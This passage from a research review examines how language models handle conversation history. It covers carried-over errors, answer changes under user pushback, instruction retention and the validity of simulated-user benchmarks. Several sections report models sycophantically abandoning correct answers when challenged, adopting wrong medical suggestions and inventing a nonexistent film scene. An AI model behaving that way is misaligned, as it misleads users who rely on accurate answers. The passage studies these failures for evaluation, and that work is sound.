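The strongest models' scores fell only a little, while GPT-OSS-20B lost about two thirds of its score. Stating in the prompt that the solution was wrong did not restore the models' scores. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts still resembled the wrong solution.

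Qwen3-32B lost 16 points here, although Qwen3 models had resisted planted errors in the adding task. This may be because a wrong proof suggests an approach, while a wrong total doesn't suggest how to add the next number. The model also had instructions to study the proof.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions and found that more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. With four options and one planted mistake, wrong answers chosen at random would match it a third of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong.

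### Do real conversations need the earlier replies?

Planted errors can establish that a bad history does harm, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns and had four models answer the user's messages again. The models were GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. Besides the full history, the researchers tried four reduced versions:

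- all the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
- only the latest user message and reply before the current request
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder instead of each reply
- only the current request

GPT-5 compared each answer with the one based on the full history. One of the researchers checked 80 of its quality judgments and agreed with 74.

Summaries and the latest exchange alone each kept quality about as high as the full history did for three of the four models, using roughly an eighth of the text. Placeholders did so for only one model, and the current request alone did so for none. The researchers' test for "about as high" was generous, since it allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. The results are good evidence that models can do without most of the text of their earlier replies, but the versions that worked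 best still kept some of their content.

So little history is enough partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained requests. In one conversation, a user asked for an imaginary Christopher Nolan film and then for a Wes Anderson one. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java. The remaining 33.1% referred back without any details, as in "And does George like it too?", which may be impossible to answer without the earlier text.

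The researchers also collected errors that models carried forward. In one of the sharded math problems, John cuts 80% of an 80-foot tree into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells the planks for $1.20 apiece, earning $96. Given only the tree's height, Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It kept using volumes for the rest of the conversation and arrived at $97.80. The assumed diameter should have cancelled out, because every log has the same thickness, but small arithmetic errors in the unnecessary volume calculations made the answer wrong. The model got $96 when placeholders replaced its earlier replies.

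GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake in a real conversation about an Android chart. It wrote code that imported parts of a software library from nonexistent locations. The user objected and supplied a correct example. GPT-5.2 agreed and changed the function names, but kept those locations.

Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, the researchers found errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in about 14% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In the 96 cases from the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the judge found no carry-over in the new answers. That makes length an unlikely cause, but the test was easy to pass because an answer can hardly repeat a mistake that is no longer there. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the same history.

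Huang and colleagues trained a filter to decide at each turn whether to keep the model's earlier replies. With the filter, the model retained over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens. The filter predicted fairly poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.61 out of 1. None of the features it used, such as the type of request, was statistically significant on its own.

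### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

Li and colleagues, who ran the September 2026 test of five models on sharded tasks, used the recorded conversations for a more direct experiment. They left the user's messages unchanged and replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote a new final reply, which they graded in the usual way.

Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1). Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that require tool calls, where all five models improved, but fell by 13.3 points on programming tasks. Across all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average, while the other four models gained.

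On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Despite the large gap between these rates, the net gain was only 108 of 1,924 conversations (5.6%), because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with.

Li and colleagues do not establish why performance on code declines. An early program may be a useful draft. A model whose earlier replies all read "Acknowledged" may also be more likely to give another short, empty reply.

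Replacing the replies also makes the history much shorter, which could explain the gain. To test this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short version gained 6.9 points and the long version 6.8, so length in words made almost no difference. The control is not exact, because the same number of words can contain a different number of tokens.

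Luck is another possible explanation. If a model succeeds on a task in six runs out of ten, a new independent attempt will turn 60% of its failures into successes and 40% of its successes into failures, whatever happens to the history. The temperature of 0 used in this test does not rule this out. Luck could account for part of the 50.9% and the 14.7%, but it should have little effect on the average gain of 2.7 points, because chance changes in the two directions balance out over all conversations.

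The control is an *unedited replay*, in which the model writes its final reply again with its original history. On 40 conversations, Qwen3-14B scored 35.8 points higher when its earlier replies were replaced than in the unedited replay. This is strong evidence that the edit affected the result. The same gain shouldn't be expected in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose these 40 from cases where the original history had led to a poor result.

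### Replacing one reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues replaced a single reply with "Acknowledged" and kept the earlier ones unchanged. The model then answered the remaining user messages again in order, so its later replies could change.

They did this for 237 conversations in which the model had done badly, though it had done well on the same tasks when given complete instructions. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score. On average across conversations, 31.5% of the replacements raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The effect of a replacement hardly depended on how close the reply was to the end of the conversation.

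Selecting failed conversations affects all these figures. A failed run on a pass-or-fail task can't get worse, so every harmful replacement must come from the 80 conversations about captions and summaries. About a third of the replacements in that group did harm.

The 63.7% also combines very different results. At least one replacement helped in 75 of the 80 caption and summary conversations, where even a tiny increase in the score counts as help. On the pass-or-fail tasks, at least one helped in 76 of 157 conversations, or 48.4%.

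Repeated attempts could account for much of even that figure. The researchers tested about six replacements per conversation. If simply rerunning the later turns had a 10% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in six attempts (pass@6) would be 47%.

The unedited replay is therefore essential here too. On the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, runs with a replaced reply scored 8.5 points higher on average than runs of the same later turns with that reply unchanged. Of 219 replacements, 57 scored higher than the unedited version, 35 scored lower and 127 scored the same. Individual replies evidently can cause failures, but the control covers only one of the five models. In a separate check, the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, and only 43 had the same kind of effect (helpful, harmful or neutral) in all three runs.

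### What changes inside Qwen3-14B

Qwen3-14B is an open model, so Li and colleagues could also examine its internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. The researchers compared these numbers at the user's later messages, where the text was identical with and without the replacement, so any difference had to come from the changed history.

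Replacements that improved the result generally changed the numbers more than replacements that had no effect. This held when the researchers compared replies within the same conversation and when they gave each type of task equal weight. Comparing all the replacements together gave the opposite result, because the helpful ones came from a different mix of tasks than the neutral ones. The differences were small, about 0.003 to 0.005 on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated.

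Any edit that changes the output would be expected to change some of the model's internal values too. The researchers tested whether these particular differences mattered by restoring the original values at the last user message and checking whether the improvement disappeared. On captioning tasks, two groups of conversations showed broadly similar patterns across the layers, but in the second group the effect in the layers chosen beforehand was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

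The model's attention weights on a reply, which determine how much information it takes from each token, did not distinguish harmful replies from neutral ones. Other measurements worked for tool calls or for code, but not for both. The experiments therefore found traces of influential replies in one model, but no general mechanism and no reliable way to identify a harmful reply before the conversation ends.

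### Why deleting every reply is a poor rule

Li and colleagues' results are evidence against removing all of a model's earlier replies in every task, although that would be the simplest way to prevent the errors those replies can cause. Removing them would have helped with tool calls, but it would have turned nearly 15% of successes into failures and made most of the models worse at programming. Developers who know what kind of task they have could do better by testing the effect of removal on each kind separately.

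Cheng and colleagues found that correct solutions in the history generally improved the next attempt. When they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after detecting an error, it handled wrong solutions better but gained less from correct ones. The model also needs its earlier replies to carry out some requests, such as changing the second paragraph of a text it wrote.

An agent's history also records its actions, but deleting a message about a booking does not cancel the booking. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a record is wrong. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the state of the database and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there.

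In one experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. The researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct one, but left the database unchanged. The next model got 44% of the upcoming entries right, compared with 50% when the history showed the mistake. Leaving the mistake in place and adding a note with the correct value raised the figure to 66%, though much of that gain came from supplying the answer. The drop from 50% to 44% is more informative, because the model did worse even though the rewritten history showed the correct value.

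In another experiment, after the agent successfully changed a database, the researchers replaced the confirmation with a message that the change had failed. In tasks where the change had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when it saw the true confirmation. The researchers falsified the confirmation rather than deleting it, but an agent with no record of a booking could make the same mistake and book twice.

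Removing a failed action from the history can also cause problems. Pakhomov and colleagues cite an experiment by Gumaan in which agents using very small models were most likely to repeat a failed tool call when the call was deleted and they started again from a clean history. Restarting this way did not raise the success rate.

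## When an answer or an instruction should change, and when it should stay

A model that keeps its earlier replies should still revise them when the user provides new information that affects the answer. In the house-resale conversation, the model should change its profit figure from $120,000 to $70,000 when the user mentions the repairs. If the user then asks only "Are you sure?", the model should keep the $70,000 figure, because the question adds no information about the sale.

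A model should change its answer when the conversation brings new evidence, or when anyone, including the model, finds an error in the answer. An instruction is neither true nor false, so evidence can't refute it. The model should follow it until the person who gave it, or someone with authority over that person, withdraws or replaces it. An *unwarranted change* is a change of answer, or a departure from an instruction, without any of these grounds. A model can also fail by keeping an answer that the user has refuted or an instruction that the user has withdrawn.

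Under this definition, whether a change is warranted depends on the reason for it. If a model abandons a wrong answer only because the user sounds annoyed, the change is unwarranted even if the new answer is right. Researchers can rarely establish the reason, so they mostly count how often right answers become wrong and wrong answers become right. "Are you sure?" is a borderline case. It contains no evidence, but it may prompt the model to check its work, and finding a mistake is a good reason to change the answer.

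### Experts, repetition and silent conflicts

Suppose a user claims to be an expert and says the answer is wrong, but gives no reason. An expert's opinion can be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

odds of an error after the objection = odds before × P(objection | wrong) / P(objection | right)

If the model gets 90% of such questions right, the odds that its answer is wrong start at 1 to 9. An objection from an expert who objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones raises those odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. The answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and on a question with four options, the other three have an average chance of only 16%. The model should keep its answer, but recheck its work, say that it is less sure and ask for the expert's reason. If it gets only 60% of such questions right, the same objection makes an error 84% likely, and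 withdrawing the answer would be reasonable.

All of this assumes that the user objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones, which the model usually can't check. An objection from someone who disputes every answer is not evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

A user who repeats a false claim adds hardly any evidence for it, because someone who sincerely believes a claim will repeat it whether or not it is true. The user may not even be arguing for the claim, only assuming it in a question. Stuff (2026) published a researcher's account of asking ChatGPT about the scene with a Hitler reference in the film *Good Will Hunting*. ChatGPT described the scene in detail, although the film has no such scene.

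An instruction is hardest to interpret when it conflicts with an earlier rule without mentioning it. A user planning a trip might write, "Ask me before you book anything", and an hour later, "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday". The user may mean the second message as permission to book, or may still expect to see the price first. Either way, the agent should still ask before booking a hotel, because the second message covers only the flight. The agent should probably ask about the flight too if the ticket is nonrefundable. If cancelling is free, it could book the flight and mention the rule. If the rule came from the developer's system prompt, the user may not have the authority to change it.

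People could reasonably disagree about the flight, so a test that marks a model wrong every time it deviates from an earlier rule will sometimes penalize a sensible reading of what the user wants.

### Two rates of switching

For answers, a simple model uses two rates. Let a be the chance that a language model leaves a correct answer when the user challenges it, and b the chance that it leaves a wrong answer for the correct one. If x_t is the accuracy after t challenges and both rates stay fixed, then

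x_{t+1} = (1 − a) × x_t + b × (1 − x_t)

Take an accuracy of 90%, with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05. Out of 100 answers, the first challenge turns 9 of the 90 correct ones wrong and corrects an average of half of one of the 10 wrong ones, which leaves 81.5%. Accuracy falls to 74.3% after the second challenge and 44.5% after the tenth. It tends to

b / (a + b)

which is 33% here, whatever the starting accuracy. At that level, the model gains as many correct answers at each turn as it loses.

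Accuracy can fall even when b is larger than a. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, the limit is 80%. A model that starts at 90% loses 4.5 points at the first challenge and gains only 2, because it has nine times as many correct answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. This may partly explain a result in *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), which tested models with repeated pushback. By the fourth turn, models had changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers and about 10% of their initially correct ones, yet Claude's accuracy fell in every subject area. Some changes must also have replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't count towards b.

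Challenges don't always lower accuracy. In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, researchers asked "Are you sure?" twice after each of 119 questions, and most of the changes were corrections. Microsoft's Copilot rose from 84.9% to 89.9%, gaining six correct answers and losing none, while Grok never changed an answer. Six corrections are too few for a good estimate of b, but they show that asking a model whether it is sure can lead it to correct some errors.

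### When fixed rates mislead

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is the fullest test of the two-rate model. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns. On about 3,000 math problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% with "Think again" and from 41.0% to 29.1% with "You are wrong". When the researchers repeated the question instead, accuracy varied by less than 3 percentage points, so the wording of the challenge seems to have caused most of the loss.

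They treated the answers as a *Markov chain* with two states, "correct" and "incorrect". In a Markov chain, the chance of moving to a new state depends only on the current state. They estimated a and b from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. After nine rounds of "Think again", the prediction was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini.

That fits fairly well over ten turns, but He and colleagues also propose the long-run limit, b/(a + b), as a measure of robustness. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", the limit was 25.8%, although the lowest accuracy they observed was 36.4%. If that low came at the last turn, the gap between the accuracy and the limit was shrinking by only about 4% per turn. Even if the rates stayed the same, the user would have to ask "Are you sure?" more than 60 times to bring the accuracy within a percentage point of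 the limit.

GPT-4.1-nano has the opposite problem. Its accuracy under "You are wrong" fell to 19.1%, below its limit of 21.8%. If the rates a and b were fixed, accuracy that started above the limit could fall below it only if they added up to more than 1, and it would then swing from one side of the limit to the other. So either the rates changed between turns or the model was switching answers extremely often. The researchers noticed fluctuations, which they attribute to uncertainty on some of the problems.

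One reason to expect the rates to change is that some answers are much less secure than others. The less secure answers tend to change first, so the average rate falls among those that remain. Suppose a model never changes half of its correct answers and has a 20% chance of changing each of the others at every challenge. The first challenge removes 10% of the correct answers, the same as if every answer had a 10% chance of changing. But after ten challenges, the model will have kept 55% of its correct answers throughout, compared with 35% if every answer had the same 10% chance.

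UNESCO and University College London presented their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The report contains signs that language models abandon correct answers when challenged. Researchers tested 33 models and repeatedly disputed the correct answers of 15 of them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and in about 80% of the cases where a model gave in, it did so at the first objection.

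Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports that models were 90% accurate on neutral questions. If accuracy on the disputed questions started at about the same level, a fall of 33 points means that the models abandoned roughly 37% of their correct answers. They would have abandoned about 29% at the first objection and only about 10% of the remainder across all later objections. A forecast of later losses based on the first objection alone would therefore be far too pessimistic.

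InternetUA also reports that every model eventually abandoned the correct answer and supported the user's false view. This can't be true for every question, because a fall of 31 to 35 points from about 90% leaves more than half the answers correct. But the report does establish that all 15 models gave in on some questions.

The rates also depend on the subject. In a 2026 *Scientific Reports* paper, described in University of Arizona News' *Study*, researchers repeated false statements to seven models, and all seven were more likely to accept them on obscure topics. A single pair of rates estimated from mixed topics would make a model look weaker than it is on familiar topics and stronger than it is on obscure ones.

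A better test of the Markov chain would compare how often the model changes an answer it has just switched to with how often it changes one it has kept through several challenges. If it changes the long-held answers less often, the current state alone isn't enough to predict the next one. The model also receives its own earlier replies, so when it has defended an answer three times, its input includes those three replies.

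### Eight ways to object to a correct answer

Reasoning models write out a derivation before they reply, which might make them better at defending a correct answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine of them on factual questions with four options and followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order. Two challenges named a particular wrong answer. The others included "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree and a claim of expertise with no argument.

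The published counts make it possible to calculate how many of its correct answers each model abandoned at least once. These are six of the nine:

| Model | Correct first answers | Abandoned at least once | Average accuracy over the eight challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 4.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 5.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 13.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 16.1% | 96.5% |
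| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40.4% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 52.3% | 86.3% |

Claude 4.5 gave the most correct initial answers but was also the most likely to change them. Its average accuracy was still 86%, because it often returned to the correct answer later. In 94 conversations it switched back and forth between answers at least three times, so whether a user ended up with the right answer could depend on when they stopped arguing.

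The Arizona researchers saw similar behavior and named it "reverberation". Marvin Slepian, the senior author and a cardiologist, warns that a critical decision could then depend on when someone asks. He also says the problem has remained unfixed over the three years of the study. But the seven models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was DeepSeek-R1, so the study doesn't show whether later models have the same problem. DeepSeek-R1's ranking as the most persuadable model is also doubtful, because it rests mainly on sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

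Li, Krishnan and Padman report that suggesting a wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. Their failure counts only partly support this. Grok-4.1 failed 44 times after the user suggested a wrong answer and 8 times after the two messages that only questioned or disagreed with it. Qwen-3 failed 9 times after a suggested wrong answer and 48 times after the other two messages.

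The unsupported claim of expertise was the least effective challenge overall. The researchers suspect that it makes models sceptical. It may also be less effective because it only asserts an error, without suggesting another answer or asking the model to reconsider. Keeping the answer was usually right, since even the least accurate of the nine models, GPT-5.2, got 82.3% of the questions right at first.

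Because the researchers challenged only correct answers, the study measures whether models keep correct answers, not whether they correct wrong ones. A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, even if it also refused to correct its mistakes. The researchers suggest that some models used the challenges to recover from errors, since their average accuracy under challenge was higher than their initial accuracy. But the average leaves out every question that the model got wrong at first, so it starts from 100%, while initial accuracy covers all the questions.

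The models' confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of only 0.57. A defence that adds the model's confidence to the conversation worked better with random values than with the real ones.

### Good suggestions and bad ones

A useful model has to accept good suggestions as well as resist bad ones. *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in 17 models, using three sets of medical questions. MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams, and JAMA CC consists of difficult real cases from medical journals.

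In the first experiment, the model chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. At each later turn, the user offers another wrong option and asks whether the model wants to stick or switch. The model succeeds only if it chooses the correct answer every time:

C_T = (1/n) Σ_i Π_t 1(model chooses the correct answer to question i at turn t)

Here n is the number of questions, the product runs over turns 1 to T, and the term after it is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One wrong choice makes the product 0, so later correct choices can't raise the score for that question. The *conversation tax* is the accuracy with all the options in one message minus C_T after the last option. Across the models, it averaged 16.4 points on MedQA, 13.5 on JAMA CC and 17.3 on MedMCQA.

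A model with a fixed ranking of the options would show no tax. It would choose the correct answer from the full list only if it ranked that answer first, and it would then keep that answer at every turn. The tax therefore measures inconsistency, but user pressure need not be the cause. The models ran at temperatures of 0.7 or 1, so making several choices gave them more opportunities for a random mistake than making one.

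Three models account for about half of the average tax. Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) all ended at about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. Tossing a coin at every turn would keep the correct answer 6.25% of the time on questions with five options, which involve four choices, and 12.5% of the time on questions with four options, which involve three. Such a close match at three sizes suggests a problem with the prompt format or with how the software read the replies. Without these models, the average tax falls to about 8, 7 and 10 points.

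The second experiment starts with a wrong option and "None of the above", which the researchers count as abstention. If the model abstains, the user suggests either the correct answer or another wrong one. *Blind switching* means that the model gives up its abstention for correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate. These are the results of both experiments on JAMA CC, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, all options at once | Accuracy, one option at a time | Adopts a wrong suggestion | Adopts the correct suggestion |
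|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 20.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3 | 60.2 | 46.9 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2 | 37.8 | 59.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7 | 12.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 52.5 | 38.9 | 47.7 | 70.6 |

Guo and colleagues overstate their results when they write that most models tend towards blind switching. On MedQA, only five of the 17 models, including the three Qwen 3 models, adopted correct and wrong suggestions at rates within 3 points of each other. The other 12 adopted correct suggestions at least 10 points more often.

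Even so, accepting half of all wrong suggestions would be a serious fault in a medical assistant. If a patient's suggestions were correct one time in five, then at the rates in the table, 54% of GPT-5.2's switches would be to the correct diagnosis, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's and 20% of Qwen 3 32B's. Qwen's figure is the same as the patient's success rate, so the patient would learn nothing from its agreement.

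The researchers also report that models' performance drops more when they defend an abstention than when they defend a correct answer. How much more is uncertain, because the published baseline figures for abstention are identical to the accuracy figures for all 17 models. The final abstention rates don't depend on that baseline. After the user had suggested every wrong option, GPT-5.2 still abstained on 69.5% of the MedQA questions and 49.0% of the JAMA CC cases.

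In the Arizona study, four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. That is a high b, but users who don't know the answer will also question correct replies, so the benefit depends on a as well.

### Training a model to be agreeable

Researchers often attribute unwarranted changes to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models trained to sound warmer with the original models. When the user added a false belief to a question, such as that London is the capital of France, the warmer models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher.

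Sycophancy would explain only about 4 points of that increase, since the warm models also made 6.8 points more errors on questions with no false belief or emotional content. The user stated the false belief in the same message as the question, so the models had no earlier answer to abandon. Still, the experiment shows that a change in tone can make a model more likely to accept a false claim.

### Rules that should last

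An instruction such as "Keep every reply under 100 words" applies to every turn. If a model follows it in 98% of replies and the failures are independent, it will produce 20 replies without a violation only 67% of the time.

The two rates can also describe instructions, with a as the chance of breaking a rule after following it and b as the chance of following it again after breaking it. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, the model follows the rule in 96% of replies in the long run, and its violations are short. If b is also 0.02, long-run compliance falls to 50%, because a model that has broken the rule usually keeps breaking it. A user can correct an occasional violation, but would have to repeat the rule to stop a lasting one.

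MultiChallenge, a benchmark that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues published in January 2025, tests four related abilities:

- *Instruction retention* is following a rule from the start of the conversation, such as a word limit, to the end.
- *Inference memory* is using a detail that the user mentioned earlier when a later request depends on it. A model should remember a nut allergy when the user asks for a dessert recipe.
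- *Reliable versioned editing* is making the latest change to a document without losing earlier ones, or returning to an earlier version on request.
- *Self-coherence* is staying consistent with earlier replies, including when the user wrongly disputes them.

Editing is the task that most clearly requires both change and stability, since the model has to alter one part of a text and leave the rest alone. Inference memory differs from the other tasks because the user gives a fact rather than a rule, and the model has to work out what follows from it.

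When the benchmark came out, every model scored below 50%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 69.6% for GPT-5. Part of the difference may come from the grading, because OpenAI used a different LLM judge after finding that the original one often made mistakes. The benchmark grades only the last reply to a prepared conversation, so it can show that a model has stopped following a rule by that point, but not how often the model would have broken it in earlier replies.

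### Forgetting a rule and breaking it

A model may break an earlier instruction for several reasons, which users often describe as forgetting. The software may have cut or summarized a long conversation history, so the model no longer receives the instruction. If the instruction is still there, the model may fail to take it into account, or may be able to state it correctly and still break it.

A tester can investigate by copying the conversation just before the violation and asking the model in the copy which rules apply. The overall chance of a violation is then

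P(break) = P(no recall) × P(break | no recall) + P(recall) × P(break | recall)

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 30 of 100 conversations but can state the rule when asked in 24 of those 30. Most of the failures are then not forgetting in the ordinary sense. But the question draws attention to the rule, so a model that can state it afterward may still have given it little weight when writing the reply.

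Comparing violation rates under different conditions avoids this difficulty. The tester can put the rule and the final request in one message, place them far apart in a conversation, or repeat the rule just before the request. If the violation rates are 10%, 30% and 15%, separating the rule from the request adds 20 percentage points, and repeating the rule removes 15 of them. Forgetting doesn't explain the 10% rate in a single message. The model may be unable to follow the rule reliably, as with the exact word counts that Jiang and colleagues asked for.

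The comparison works only if the rule still applies. If the user who asked for replies under 100 words later requests a detailed two-page report, they probably want a long reply. The limit should apply again to the next ordinary question, and a tester who checks only the report would not find out whether the model returns to it.

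## Whether simulated users and automatic grading measure what matters

In most of the tests described so far, a language model plays the user and a program or another model grades the result. The scores predict how well an agent will do with people only if the simulated user behaves enough like a person and the grading is correct. Researchers have checked both assumptions, mostly on τ-bench, where a program compares the final database with an answer key.

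### People in place of the simulated customer

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had roughly 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. With the American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2%.

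This average gap is small because larger gaps in opposite directions partly offset each other. Simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, which the agent never solved with a simulated customer but solved in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. It overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks, which the agent solved in 60% of simulated runs but in only 39.0% of conversations with Americans.

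Part of this pattern is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 31% will fail five runs in a row about 16% of the time. The researchers chose the hardest tasks because all five runs had failed, so new simulated runs might have produced some successes too. The result on the moderate tasks is harder to explain this way. The agent's average over all the shop tasks was about 68%, so chance should have made tasks with a measured success rate of 60% look slightly harder than they were, not easier. But only three tasks are in that group.

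The results also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates for these two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

The success rate with participants may differ from the rate with real customers. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with participants and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with participants and 40% of those with simulated users. Participants worked from written instructions, which they could misread or only partly carry out. Real customers can be unclear about what they want, but they don't have to learn it from instructions.

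Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people in the United States and 31 simulated users across all 165 shop and airline tasks. They kept only conversations in which an LLM judge found that the participant had played the role properly. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the user, reaching 77.8%.

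The simulated users were more cooperative. These are the shares of user messages with certain features:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when asked for a name and ZIP code, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

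A simulated user can sound unlike a person and still predict the success rate fairly well. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates within each level. The average gap between groups of human participants was 8.1 points. The gap between participants and users simulated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the same, although the model scored only 60 out of 100 on the researchers' overall index of likeness to people. GPT-5.1 scored 74 on the index, but its gap was 17.2 points.

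Simulated users are less useful for measuring satisfaction. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale, but it was slightly stricter in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

### A user who follows the script

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures whether a simulated user follows its instructions, such as waiting until the agent asks before giving a detail, rather than whether it resembles a person. Claude Opus 4.8 turned the instructions for each of 375 tasks into a list of criteria, usually four to eight, and graded the conversations against them. The score is the share of conversations in which the simulated user met every criterion.

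One simulated customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." This broke the rules of the test, though a real caller might well do the same. A high score means that the test ran as its designers intended, but it doesn't measure whether real customers talk like the simulated ones.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout, the average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending only on which of seven models simulated the user. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini as a simulated user narrows the range from 15.2 points to 7.6.

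The simulated user broke at least one rule in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs. Most often it volunteered information too early, which hardly affected the success rate but saved the agent about one tool call in successful runs. A test of whether agents ask for missing details may therefore pass an agent that never had to ask.

Jain and Sandhu's own grading is imperfect too. On the telecom tasks, they used a program to check whether the user had taken the required actions, such as changing a phone setting. In 23 of the 54 conversations where the program found a missing action, the LLM judge had marked every criterion as met.

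### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

The Princeton study left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit, by researchers at Amazon, had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared the agents' results on the full set with those on the 26 remaining tasks:

| Measure | Effect of removing the faulty tasks |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Clearly higher across the models |
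| Predictability | Higher for almost all models, mainly because of calibration |
| Safety | Higher for almost all models |
| Consistency | No reliable improvement |
| Robustness | No reliable improvement |

Removing faulty tasks improves measured calibration, because an agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency can rise or fall. An agent that fails an impossible task every time gets a perfect consistency score, so removing that task lowers the average, while removing an ambiguous task with mixed results raises it. Robustness is a ratio of two success rates, so it stays the same if impossible tasks lower both rates by the same proportion.

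*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a second audit, which found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

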